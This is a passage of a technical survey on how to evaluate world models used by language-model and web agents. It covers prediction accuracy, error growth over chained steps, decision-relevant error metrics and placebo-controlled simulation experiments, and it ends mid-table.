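Simply counting the predictions that come true favours a planner that makes vague ones. The expectation of "reliable pages" in SR2AM's crocodile task is so loose that it can hardly fail, while a more useful prediction, such as "a table listing each sighting by year", could easily turn out wrong.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) keeps vague predictions from scoring well by having a judge pick which of two real pages the action produced. The other page came from a different action at the same decision point, and the judge sees only the prediction and the two pages. If the prediction fits both, the judge has to guess, so a vague planner scores about 50%. A planner that predicts what its action will change can approach 100%.

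One distinctive detail is enough to pass this test, so passing is weak evidence that the rest of the prediction is correct. The test also needs a page produced by an action the agent did not take, which an ordinary log does not contain.

### Matching planned steps with real ones

A plan may include a step such as "find the number of sightings in the database", which takes a search, two clicks and some scrolling. The prediction for that step will fail if the experimenter compares it with the first observation, because the agent has not reached the data yet. But if a match with any later observation counts, almost every prediction will succeed.

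The experimenter needs a rule, fixed in advance, for when a planned step ends. The step could end when the agent begins the next planned step, writes a new plan or has taken a certain number of actions. The experimenter then compares the prediction with what the agent has observed by that point and records the prediction as fulfilled, contradicted or untested.

Reported results should include the untested predictions. Suppose that, of 100 predictions, 60 come true, 15 turn out false and the agent abandons the plan before reaching the other 25. Accuracy among the tested predictions is 80%, but accuracy over all 100 could be from 60% to 85%. The true figure is probably below 80%, because agents tend to abandon plans that are going badly.

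### Actions that the agent did not take

Planners often predict the results of several actions and carry out only one. In *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), the world model predicts an observation for every candidate action, a language model scores the predictions, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. The log then contains an outcome only for that action.

The share of tested predictions shrinks further when the planner looks several steps ahead. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that simulates a short future for each candidate action, takes one action and starts again from the new observation. With three candidates and three steps each, the agent would make nine predictions, and the next observation would test one of them.

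The tested predictions are also not a random sample, because the planner's predictions influence which actions the agent takes. If the planner wrongly expects a useless link to contain the answer, the agent will click it and the mistake will appear in the log. But the log won't show the mistake if the planner wrongly expects the best link to lead to an error page, because the agent will choose another link. The planner can therefore be highly accurate about the actions taken and still make serious errors about the actions rejected, and those errors may be why the agent rejected them.

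Testing the rejected actions requires branching, which means trying each action from the same starting state. This works in a game or a copied website. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) explains that it often fails in a company's systems because they may contain millions of records with different access rules, which makes a faithful copy impractical or forbidden. Trying several actions in the live system doesn't work either, because deleting a file in one trial removes it from all the others.

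Their agent instead sends read-only queries to the live system. An experimenter could use such queries to check part of a prediction about a rejected action. If the action was deleting a file, the queries could show whether the file exists and who may delete it, but not what would happen after the deletion.

### From one step to a chain

One-step accuracy measures how often the model predicts the next state correctly when given the real history. In a longer simulation, the model builds on its own predictions, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for later predictions. If each step is correct with probability $p$ and errors are independent, the chance that all $k$ steps are correct is $p^k$. The table applies this formula to the fine-tuned Qwen model's one-step scores.

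| Environment | One step (%) | 5 steps (%) | 10 steps (%) | 30 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.87 | 99.4 | 98.7 | 96.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 98.60 | 93.2 | 86.8 | 65.5 |
| WebShop | 79.05 | 30.9 | 9.5 | 0.1 |

When a state consists of numbers, such as a position, errors can grow or shrink along the way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the usual bound in approximate form. If each prediction adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, and each step multiplies an existing error by at most $L$, the error after $H$ steps is at most

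$$\epsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $L=1.2$, the error after 10 steps can reach 0.26, or 26 times the error of a single prediction. With $L=0.8$, it can't exceed 0.045, because each step shrinks the earlier errors.

Real errors are not independent. In *Grid-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol produced the correct grid 95% of the time after one event. The formula predicts about 46% after 16 events and 5% after 64, and the measured figures were 45% and 13%. The model likely did better than predicted on the longest lists partly because some kinds of event stayed easy while others were hard from the start. The model wrote only the final grid, so this test differs slightly from feeding written predictions back in, but both require the model to keep track of a changing state.

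Ranking the models by their one-step scores gave the wrong order for longer sequences. After one event, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 predicted the state correctly 77% and 78% of the time, ahead of Claude 5 Sonnet at 71%. After 16 events, Claude 5 Sonnet was correct 32% of the time and the other two 9% and 6%.

The same problem appears outside language models. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of a world model for moving between two rooms, and measured their one-step errors relative to a baseline in which nothing moves. The version with the largest error, 0.829 of the baseline, reached 80% of distant goals when given more steps. The versions with errors of 0.410 and 0.116 reached 14% and 26%. Each success rate comes from only 50 episodes, but the gap between 80% and the other two is far too large to be chance.

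A planner can limit the growth of errors by returning to real observations often. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists this among several partial remedies. SR2AM mostly works this way, since most of its plans look only one step ahead. One-step accuracy covers most of what such an agent's planner does, but an agent that simulates ten steps ahead needs a separate score for each depth.

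### Whole tasks inside a world model

*From Word to World* also tests chains by their results. An agent works through a whole task with the world model in place of the environment, and the experimenters replay its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it works directly in the real environment. The figures below are averages over seven agents, with the fine-tuned Qwen model as the world model.

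| Environment | Success in the real environment (%) | Success inside the world model (%) | Success when replayed (%) | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.2 | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 45.4 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5 | 99.9 | 91.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2 | 21.8 | 20.1 | 0.67 |

These chains held up much better than the exact-match scores suggest. At 70.6% accuracy per step in TextWorld, only 3% of ten-step chains would be free of mismatches, yet the consistency ratio was 0.92. Some mismatches were only differences in wording, and others evidently did not affect the actions needed. Multiplying one-step scores therefore shows how soon a mismatch is likely, but not whether the plan will fail, which depends on whether the error affects a decision.

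The survey by Li and colleagues describes the ratio as the share of runs successful in the world model that also succeed in reality, which would be a different measure. In WebShop, replays succeeded 92% as often as runs inside the world model, so the model rarely predicted a success that did not happen. The ratio is low mainly because agents succeeded less often inside the world model than in the real shop. Li and colleagues attribute this to search results, which the model had to invent. When they started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

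For weak agents, the ratio can be based on very few successes. GPT-4o-mini's ratio in WebShop was 0.16, but the percentages are consistent with one successful replay in 103 attempts.

The agent's behaviour also affects the result. In ScienceWorld, a world model trained on 4,000 of GPT-4o's runs gave GPT-4o-mini a ratio of 0.49. Training on the same number of runs from four different agents raised it to 0.81. A world model that is accurate for one agent's actions may therefore be less accurate for another's, or for the same agent's after retraining.

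### Recognising the next state and planning a procedure

*R-WoM* is often cited as evidence that language models predict single steps well but fail over long sequences. Mei and colleagues tested three models on tasks from WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use. In one test, the model was given the current state, an action and two possible next states. The wrong next state was the most similarly worded observation from the same run. In another test, the model wrote a plan for the whole task, and a language-model judge compared it with a procedure from a tutorial.

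| Model | Next state identified (%) | Plan matches the procedure (%) | Plan matches, with tutorials supplied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 77 | 50 | 90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81 | 55 | 85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86 | 65 | 95 |

The first two columns are not directly comparable. Guessing would identify the right state half the time, but random actions would almost never match a tutorial. A model that recognised only 54% of the states and guessed the rest would score 77%. Recognising the right state is also easier than writing it unaided. The second test requires actions instead of predicted states, so a model could predict the result of every click and still fail because it doesn't know where a menu is.

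The tutorials' effect supports that explanation. They raised scores by 30 to 40 points without making the plans shorter, so missing knowledge of the software probably caused more of the failures than accumulated errors did. But the judge's reference procedures also came from tutorials, so the models may have done well partly by copying the expected answer.

The samples were also small. The detailed results for the first test are consistent with 100 questions, and every score in the second is a multiple of 5%, so it may have had as few as 20 tasks. With 20 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. A direct test of long sequences would fix the actions, have the model predict each state in turn from its own earlier predictions, and compare each prediction with the state the real software reaches.

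## Which prediction errors change the agent's choice?

A planner uses its predictions to compare actions, so an error matters only if it changes which action looks best. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a "Send" button that leads to a login page. To decide whether to click it, an agent may only need to know that it will have to log in. A prediction that got the layout, logo and footer right but left out the login form would score well on most accuracy measures, yet be much less useful.

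### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. The planners they study evaluate a state by looking one step ahead and adding the immediate reward to the value of whatever state follows. For an agent that chooses its actions by a policy $\pi$, the result is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=E\big[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\big]$$

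Here $A$ is the action the policy takes in state $s$, $r$ is the reward, $v(S')$ is the value of the next state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The world model supplies the rewards and the probabilities of the next states. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of value functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v=\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal{V}$$

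where the tilde marks the calculation with the second model. The models may predict different states as long as the planner computes the same values from them.

Suppose a link opens one of two versions of a product page with equal probability, and both show the price the agent needs. A world model that always predicts the first version is wrong half the time, but it is value equivalent to the real shop because both pages are worth the same to the agent. If the agent later needs a review that only the second version shows, the model is no longer value equivalent.

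Adding a policy or value function to the sets can rule out more models. Once the sets cover all possible policies and value functions, only a perfect model of the environment remains. An agent with a narrow job can therefore use a much simpler world model than an agent that must handle any task.

Grimm and colleagues also prove that the usual way of training a world model, which is to fit the observed transitions, can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. A small model can't represent every detail, and this method makes it compromise across all of them. In their experiments on small control problems, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to fit the transitions, especially when the models were small.

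### Moving the error while keeping its total fixed

Value equivalence is a yes-or-no condition, but Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measure how far a model falls short on the features that affect the decision. They built an eight-by-eight grid in which an agent has to pick up a key, go through a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six affect the decision: the coordinates of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are a colour that stays fixed during each episode, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two moving objects that have no effect.

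The decision-relevant error compares a predicted sequence of $H$ states with the real one:

$$\text{DRPE}=E\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\right]$$

Here $\hat s_{t,j}$ is the predicted value of feature $j$ after $t$ steps, $s_{t,j}$ is the real value, and $w_j$ is the feature's weight. Irrelevant features have a weight of zero. Giving all 12 features the same weight turns the formula into the total error.

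The grid is small enough to calculate the best possible result from every state, so the researchers found each feature's weight by changing that feature alone and measuring how much the state's value changed. Of the six relevant features, the agent's horizontal position received the largest weight (0.29) and the door the smallest (0.10). Giving all six equal weights ranked the models just as well.

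The researchers controlled which features had errors by adding random noise to the features predicted by the grid's true rules. They combined eight levels of noise on the relevant features with six levels on the irrelevant ones, which gave 48 models. They ran the same planner with each model. It simulated every sequence of four moves, looked up the value of each predicted end state, made the first move of the best sequence and then planned again from the real state.

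| Noise on relevant features (cells) | Noise on irrelevant features (share of their range) | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 97 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.151 | 0 | 97 |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.864 | 0 | 97 |

The two models in the middle rows differ by 1% in total error and by 60 percentage points in success. The last model has 12 times the total error of the one above it but still succeeds as often as a perfect model. Across 77 pairs of models whose total errors were within 10% of each other, the rank correlation between the difference in decision-relevant error and the difference in success was 0.97.

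The researchers then added seven neural networks that had learned the rules from data. Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error. A value of −1 would mean that models with more error always succeed less often.

These correlations partly reflect how the researchers built the test. The planner never reads the irrelevant features, so noise on them cannot affect its choices. The researchers added so much of this noise that total error ranks the models badly. Among the eight models without it, total error ranks the models by success just as well as decision-relevant error does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions depend on relevant features by definition. The experiment shows how misleading total error can be, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with real models.

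### Why small errors are harmless and deep plans are fragile

The planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest cell before looking up its value. An error of less than half a cell therefore has no effect, but a slightly larger one can make the planner read the value of the wrong cell. Errors add up over the simulated steps. If they are independent, the total error after four steps is typically twice the error after one, and the normal distribution gives the chance that a coordinate lands in the wrong cell.

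| Noise per step (cells) | Wrong cell after one step (%) | Wrong cell after four steps (%) | Measured success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Below 0.01 | 1 | 97 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 21 | 85 |
| 0.35 | 15 | 48 | 37 |

Wang and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the planner looked and found that noise on the relevant features did more damage the further ahead it looked. Noise of 0.20 was almost harmless when the planner looked one step ahead but often misled it when it looked four steps ahead. Noise on the irrelevant features made no difference at any depth.

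A similar threshold exists in a shopping task. If the user's limit is \$50, predicting \$42 for an item that sells for \$45 does no harm, but the smaller error of predicting \$49 for one that sells for \$51 can lead to a purchase the user did not want.

Another disadvantage of deeper search is that the planner must compare more outcomes. With four possible moves, it compares four outcomes at depth one and 256 at depth four. When many are nearly tied, it often chooses the one it overestimates most, much as a hindsight oracle favours lucky runs.

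### The same model on a different task

Which prediction errors are relevant depends on the task as well as the environment. In a second version of the grid, the colour determines which of two goals is safe, and entering the other ends the episode with a penalty. The researchers compared a model with noise on the colour and a model with equal noise on the flipping bit. The models' total errors were 0.310 and 0.333, respectively.

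Both models succeeded 97% of the time on the original task. On the new task, one still succeeded 97% of the time, but the one with the noisy colour succeeded only 82% of the time, despite its smaller total error. Of its 240 episodes, 35 ended at the wrong goal and eight ran out of time.

A world model for a web agent therefore needs a separate score for each kind of task. Delivery times may not matter if the user wants the cheapest printer, but they may determine the choice if the user needs it tomorrow. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) found that the amount of information an agent had to retain in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld also depended strongly on the task.

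### Rare decisive events

Even an average over the right features can hide an error that makes the agent fail. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. When the agent picked it up, the network predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying the key", and the planner treats anything below 0.5 as not carrying it. Every simulated route through the door therefore looked useless, so the agent wandered around the first room and never reached the goal.

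The failing network's average squared error on the carrying feature was only 0.070. A network trained partly on skilled play had a higher average error, 0.080, yet networks trained on that data succeeded about 75% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers added noise only to the better networks' predictions during planning, to stop the agent from going in circles. Still, nobody could have predicted the failure from the average error.

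The remedy is to score such events separately, for example by testing predictions only at the steps where the agent picks up a key, submits a form or makes a payment. Severity also needs its own score. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that fewer minor collisions do not improve safety if a catastrophic one becomes more likely.

Decision-relevant error did not correctly rank the seven learned networks by success. Its correlation with success was +0.43, the same as for total error, so networks with more error tended to succeed more often, though seven networks are too few to establish a trend. One network, trained only on the relevant features, had the lowest decision-relevant error, 0.011, but succeeded just 4% of the time. Features that are irrelevant to the decision can still matter as inputs to the next prediction, and the researchers attribute this network's failure to its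 simulations drifting away from anything it had seen in training.

### Errors shared by every action

The grid experiment relied on a list of relevant features. Another approach is to compare the predicted results of several actions from the same state. Suppose the true scores of three actions are 3, 5 and 6, where lower is better. If a model predicts 13, 15 and 16, every prediction is off by 10, but the agent still chooses the first action, which is the best. A model that predicts 4.5, 3.5 and 6 is off by at most 1.5, yet it leads the agent to choose the second action instead.

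Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, turn this into a measure for robot planners that predict from images. Let $c_k$ be the true cost of candidate $k$ and $\hat c_k$ the predicted cost. Stretching all the predictions by the same positive factor $a$ or shifting them by the same amount $b$ never changes which one is lowest. The "decision-relevant residual" is the largest error that remains after the best such adjustment:

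$$\text{DRR}=\inf_{a>0,\,b}\;\max_k\,\lvert a\hat c_k+b-c_k\rvert$$

The true cost of the chosen candidate can exceed that of the best one by at most twice this residual, because in the worst case the model underestimates one and overestimates the other by the full residual. If every other candidate's true cost exceeds the best one's by more than that, the planner will always pick the best. Lu and colleagues use an average version of the residual in their experiments, which equals $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ when the correlation $\rho$ between predicted and true costs is positive.

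They ran 128 candidate plans from each starting state in a simulator to find the true result of each. They then trained existing world models further, in 18 combinations of model, task and method. Reductions in the residual predicted improvements in the chosen plans with a rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for reductions in squared prediction error. Training reduced the squared error by 23% in both a pushing task and a cube task. In the pushing task, the residual fell by 19%, and training closed 57% of the gap between the chosen plans and those the planner would have chosen given the true outcomes. In the cube task, the residual fell by 3% and the gap closed by only 8%, a change that could be due to chance.

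An error shared by all the predicted states can still change the agent's choice. Suppose the goal is at position 0 and two actions lead to positions 1 and −2. The first action ends closer to the goal. If the model adds 2 to both positions, it predicts 3 and 0, and the planner picks the second action. Adding the same amount to every cost would not change the choice, but shifting every predicted state can change the costs calculated from those states by different amounts.

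In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) split prediction error into a part shared by all candidate actions and a part specific to each action. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the action-specific part improved the choice of actions more than correcting only the shared part, although it left more total error. But in a separate study of another model, correcting the shared part helped more on two tasks. Testing the effect on choices directly is therefore safer than assuming that shared errors cancel.

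### Finding the relevant features in language and web tasks

A web agent is not given a list of the features that matter. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the feature weights in their grid from a learned model, but the estimates put 39% to 42% of the weight on irrelevant features. The resulting error measure predicted success no better than total error.

A partly wrong list of features can also weaken the correlation with success. In the 48 noise models, adding only colour to the six relevant features weakened it from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out three relevant features did not weaken it, but only because these models have similar noise on all six, so the noise on any one indicates the noise on the others. A real model might make its errors on a feature that the list omits.

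Researchers working with text have tried three ways to address this problem. The simplest is to choose by hand which facts to compare. *MemWM* (2026) extracts facts from the predicted and real states and compares those instead of the wording. These facts include object locations and whether a container is open in household tasks, and product identifiers and prices in WebShop. Changing "the fridge is closed" to "the fridge is open" changes only one word but makes one of the facts wrong. The choice of facts is fixed for each environment, though, so the score doesn't reflect whether a particular user cares about the price.

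In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead score a predicted state by its effect on an agent's behaviour. They measure the probability that a fixed language model assigns to the next action in a recorded run, first given the real state and then given the predicted one. The score falls as the difference between the two probabilities grows. They tested the score by altering 100 real observations in known ways.

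| Change to the real observation | Word overlap (F1) | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant content removed | 0.803 | 0.763 |
| Target of the next action removed | 0.961 | 0.100 |
| Content shuffled | 1.000 | 0.671 |

Word overlap ranks the loss of the target as the smaller error because the target takes up so few words. GPT-4o also ranked it as smaller when it rated the similarity of the observations without seeing the next action. The behaviour score correctly ranks it as the larger error.

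The last row shows a weakness of the behaviour score. Shuffling the page removed no information, yet it lowered the score more than leaving out irrelevant content did. The language model is evidently sensitive to the order of a page, and another agent may not be. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that the score works least well when several actions are plausible, since it checks only the recorded one. The score measures whether an error would change what the agent does, but it can't show whether the change would be for the worse, because the recorded action may be a poor choice.

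The third approach is to look for what distinguishes the results of different actions. In the matching test from *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, a judge uses the prediction to pick the real next page from two candidates. This test can also serve as a training reward. To get the alternative pages without new runs, the researchers merged recorded runs that had passed through the same page, which gave them 7,730 decision points with more than one known outcome.

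With predictions from a model trained this way, the judge picked the right page 80.8% of the time. With predictions from the same base model, trained on the same data to reproduce the whole next page, it was right 47.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. The matching-trained model's predictions were also more useful for choosing actions. In this test, a ranking model had to place the preferred action above four others. On average, it succeeded 55.8% of the time without predictions, 67.6% with predictions from WebWorld-8B, which writes out whole pages, and 72.7% with predictions from the model trained by matching.

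But a feature can distinguish two pages without being relevant to the task. A prediction could pass the matching test by giving the correct page's heading and still get the price wrong, which may be the only error that matters for a shopper with a \$50 limit.

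## Does an agent choose better because it simulates outcomes?

Even a prediction that is right about everything relevant makes no difference if the agent would have chosen the same action without it. To test whether simulation improves an agent's choices, an experimenter therefore has to remove only the predictions. In the most careful experiment of this kind, an agent's own simulations did not improve its individual choices but did help it finish more tasks, apparently in large part because they repeated things it already knew.

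### What disappears along with the simulator

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, a web agent whose planner uses a language model to suggest a few actions, describe how each would change the page, and score each description for progress towards the goal. The agent then takes the highest-scoring action. With GPT-4o as the language model, WebDreamer completed 37.0% of 100 tasks on live websites, compared with 26.0% for an agent that acted without comparing options.

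Gu and colleagues then removed the simulation and had GPT-4o score the actions alone. On a set of shopping tasks, this version did slightly better than the agent that didn't compare actions, but much worse than the full WebDreamer. They concluded that the simulation is crucial.

Removing the simulation from WebDreamer also removes text about the action. The full version scores a few sentences instead of a short command such as clicking "Electronics", and those sentences may state the purpose of the click and the model's existing assumptions about the shop. This extra text could improve the scoring even if the predicted page is wrong.

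Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, found an early sign that true and simulated outcomes have different effects. GPT-4o picked the right action out of ten 53% of the time, and 73% of the time when it also saw the real page each action led to. In a separate test on 200 tasks, an agent that scored actions without predictions completed 18.0%. It completed 17.5%, one task fewer, with predictions from GPT-4o-mini, and 22.0%, eight tasks more, with predictions from a Llama model that the researchers had trained on the same websites.

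A placebo note takes the place of the prediction in the planner's input but lacks the information under test. It separates the effect of that information from the effect of receiving a note, just as a pill without the active ingredient lets a drug trial separate the effect of the drug from the effect of taking a pill.

### One planner, nine kinds of note

In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (November 2026), Mu Chen and Zhimei Chen used a fixed planner like WebDreamer's and changed only the note attached to each candidate action. They collected 1,590 decision points from 267 ALFWorld games.

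Each decision point has four candidate actions. One is the action that a classical planning program would take, two are other possible actions, and one is impossible at that moment, such as taking a mug from a shelf the agent has already left. A language model, called the scorer, reads the task, the recent history, one candidate and its note, and rates the candidate from 1 to 9. The same model writes the simulations.

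The game's rules are available in a formal language, so the planning program can calculate exactly how good each candidate is:

$$Q^*(s,a)=1+\text{length of the shortest plan from the state that follows } a$$

The scorer's choice is correct if no other candidate has a lower $Q^*$. A random choice would be correct about 26% of the time. The table shows the share of correct choices with each kind of note.

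| Note attached to each action | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen3.8-27B (%) | Gemma-4-31B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Generic text, as long as the simulation | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Purpose of the action, without an outcome | 69.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Own simulations, shuffled among the actions | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| True observation, with success and failure flipped | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |
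| True observations, shuffled among the actions | 56.2 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| True observation, with newly seen objects hidden | 74.8 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| True observation | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

True observations raised accuracy by 8.1 to 11.0 percentage points, while the models' own simulations changed it by between −1.2 and +0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Flipped or shuffled true observations lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 11.5 points, so the simulations' lack of effect can't be explained by the scorer ignoring its notes. Generic text made almost no difference, so the length of a note doesn't matter here.

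The gain from true observations overstates what a better simulator could achieve, because the planning program has access to the location of every object. At 572 of the decision points, the best action was to visit or open a place that the agent's history had not mentioned. The true observation at these points reveals what is inside, which no simulator could determine, and it raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points. The row with hidden objects is a fairer reference because it shows what each action does without revealing what the agent would find. That information raised accuracy by about 2.5 points for the two larger models, so even a simulator that applied the rules perfectly could have added only a little, unless it also guessed well where objects were.

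A second way of scoring shows why placebos are necessary. When Gemma-31B saw all four candidates side by side, it picked the best one 63.6% of the time without notes and 69.2% of the time with its own simulations. An experimenter who only removed the simulator would have credited the simulations with a 5.6-point gain. But generic text raised accuracy to 70.3%, and statements of purpose raised it to 79.2%. Gemma-31B evidently handled this format badly when the candidates had no notes, and almost any text helped.

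### Why the simulations added nothing

Chen and Chen compared each simulation with the game's actual response and found that whether the action was possible mattered most. The game returns "Nothing happens." when an action is impossible, but Llama-8B predicted success for 86% of these actions.

In one game, the agent stood at a garbage can where it had just seen the CD it needed. Without notes, Llama-8B gave the correct move, taking the CD, its highest rating, 7.34. It then simulated going to the garbage can, where it already was, and described arriving and finding the CD. This raised its rating of the useless move from 6.82 to 7.47, and the agent chose it. When it saw the true observation instead, it rated the move 5.04.

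The larger models made this mistake for only about a quarter of the impossible actions. But even without notes, they rarely chose such actions (3.7% of decisions for Qwen-27B and 2.6% for Gemma-31B). Qwen-27B's simulations also predicted the failure mostly when the warning was unnecessary because its scorer already ranked the impossible action last. They were correct in 83.6% of those decisions, but in only 62.3% of the others.

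All three models were poor at predicting what the agent would find, with F1 scores of 0.16 to 0.18, but how well they predicted had little to do with whether they chose correctly.

Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, Chen and Chen corrected only the simulations' errors about whether an action was possible. Accuracy was then 5.2 points higher than with no notes for Llama-8B, and just over 2 points higher for each of the larger models.

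In the second, they gave each scorer simulations that another model had written. Qwen-27B's simulations raised Llama-8B's accuracy by 5.0 points, although Llama-8B's own simulations had not helped it. Qwen-27B's simulations did not help Gemma-31B, which was already about as good as Qwen-27B at judging which actions were possible. Llama-8B's simulations lowered Qwen-27B's accuracy by 3.3 points and Gemma-31B's by 2.5. A simulation can therefore improve a choice, provided that the model that wrote it has information the scorer lacks.

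Asking the models to check an action's preconditions before simulating it was a poor substitute. With this check, Llama-8B predicted success for only 32% of impossible actions, but it also predicted failure for a quarter of possible ones, and its choices did not improve.

### Whole games

Chen and Chen also let agents play 134 games from start to finish, with a limit of 40 steps. At each step, the model sampled eight actions, kept up to four different ones, attached a note to each and took the one with the highest rating. They left out Llama-8B because it had solved only nine of 274 games in a pilot run.

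| Note | Qwen-27B: games solved (%) | Qwen-27B: average steps | Qwen-27B: moves to places already visited (%) | Gemma-31B: games solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring, first action taken | 74.6 | 17.4 | 51 | 77.6 |
| None | 81.3 | 17.3 | 39 | 70.9 |
| Purpose of the action | 86.6 | 15.8 | 31 | 73.9 |
| Recalled observation | 87.3 | 14.7 | 29 | 72.4 |
| Own simulation | 90.3 | 13.7 | 32 | 76.9 |
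| Own simulations, shuffled | 76.1 | 20.8 | 40 | not tested |
| True observation | 88.8 | 12.7 | 35 | 77.6 |

Simulations that had been useless for single decisions now raised Qwen-27B's success by 9.0 points, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 14.2. True observations did no better. (The difference between 90.3% and 88.8% is two games.)

The recalled observation, which predicts nothing, is the most informative placebo here. If the action is to go somewhere or open something, the note repeats what the agent last saw there or records that it has not been there yet. These notes alone produced two thirds of the gain. Shuffling the simulations more than erased the gain, so the text has to be about the action it accompanies.

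One game, in which the agent had to put a watch in a safe, shows how a wrong simulation can help. Without notes, Qwen-27B searched shelves 1 to 12, two cabinets and the safe, then searched the same 12 shelves again and failed. With its own simulations, it first considered an armchair and a dresser and imagined a watch at both. Only the dresser had one, but the agent went to the armchair. It never visited the dresser, but it moved on through other likely places, found a watch in a drawer and finished in 16 steps.

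Across all of Qwen-27B's games, when the agent followed a simulation that placed the target somewhere new, the target was there 32% of the time. Without notes, the agent found the target on 16% of first visits to a place. So the simulations contained useful beliefs about where people keep things, even though most of the imagined objects weren't there. Chen and Chen argue that the model held these beliefs already and that writing them down put them to use.

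Gemma-31B's results are less encouraging. Scoring without notes lowered its solve rate by 6.7 points, and adding simulations raised it by only 6.0. The agent that took its first action and never simulated anything solved 77.6% of the games, one game more than the agent with simulations. On these results, a developer using Gemma-31B would do just as well without the planner.

### Why a note can help over a game but not at one decision

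Chen and Chen attribute the difference to the history. At a single decision with fixed options, the scorer already uses the information it has. Later in a game, it has to search a long record to work out what a bare command such as "go to shelf 4" implies, and the note already contains the result of that search.

This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. The single decisions came mostly from early in a game (the median was step 3), and from runs of a planning program that took random actions a quarter of the time. By step 3, an agent has had little chance to search the same shelves twice, the habit that the notes reduced most. Small effects can also add up over a game. A test of single decisions could easily miss the effect of a note that improves one choice in a hundred, but that note would improve at least one choice in about one game in six.

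The prompts include at most the last ten steps. In the game with the watch, the observations of the first shelves were no longer in the prompt when the agent returned to them. A recalled observation may therefore have given the scorer facts missing from its prompt, rather than repeating information it already had. Testing the same notes at decision points from late in the agent's own games, with the full history in the prompt, would distinguish between these explanations.

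The experiment covers one text game with fixed rules, three open models of modest size, and simulations that look one step ahead. Only two of the models played whole games, each with one random seed. Larger models or deeper simulations might give different results.

### Phone apps and desktop software

Two studies of other kinds of agent also found that predictions add little, although neither used placebo notes.

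In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define the decision value of a world model as how much its predictions improve choices compared with a scorer that judges the same actions directly. To measure it for phone apps, they trained two scorers from the same base model on the same actions and labels, but gave only one of them the predicted next screen. They compared the scorers by AUROC, which is how often a scorer ranks an action that matches a recorded demonstration above one that does not. Adding the predicted screens changed the AUROC by −0.0003 on one set of actions and by +0.0005 on another, with 95% intervals within 0.004 of zero.

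This is strong evidence about ranking, but matching a demonstration is different from completing a task. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not rule out a benefit in live use.

They also gave the same predicted screens to scorers without special training. Compared with the agent's first choice, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the scorer and rose by 2.5 points with Claude Opus 4.8. The predictions were identical, so a gain from simulation can't be attributed to the world model alone. The gain with Opus may come entirely from its being a better judge of actions.

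In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed desktop agents the real outcomes of their candidate actions instead of predicted ones. Before each choice, they branched from the current state of the virtual computer and took screenshots of what each candidate action led to. Some agents also had a tutorial for the task. The table shows Qwen3-VL-32B's success on 360 tasks, averaged over three runs with a limit of 50 steps.

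| What the scorer saw for each action | With a tutorial (%) | Without a tutorial (%) |
|---|---|---|
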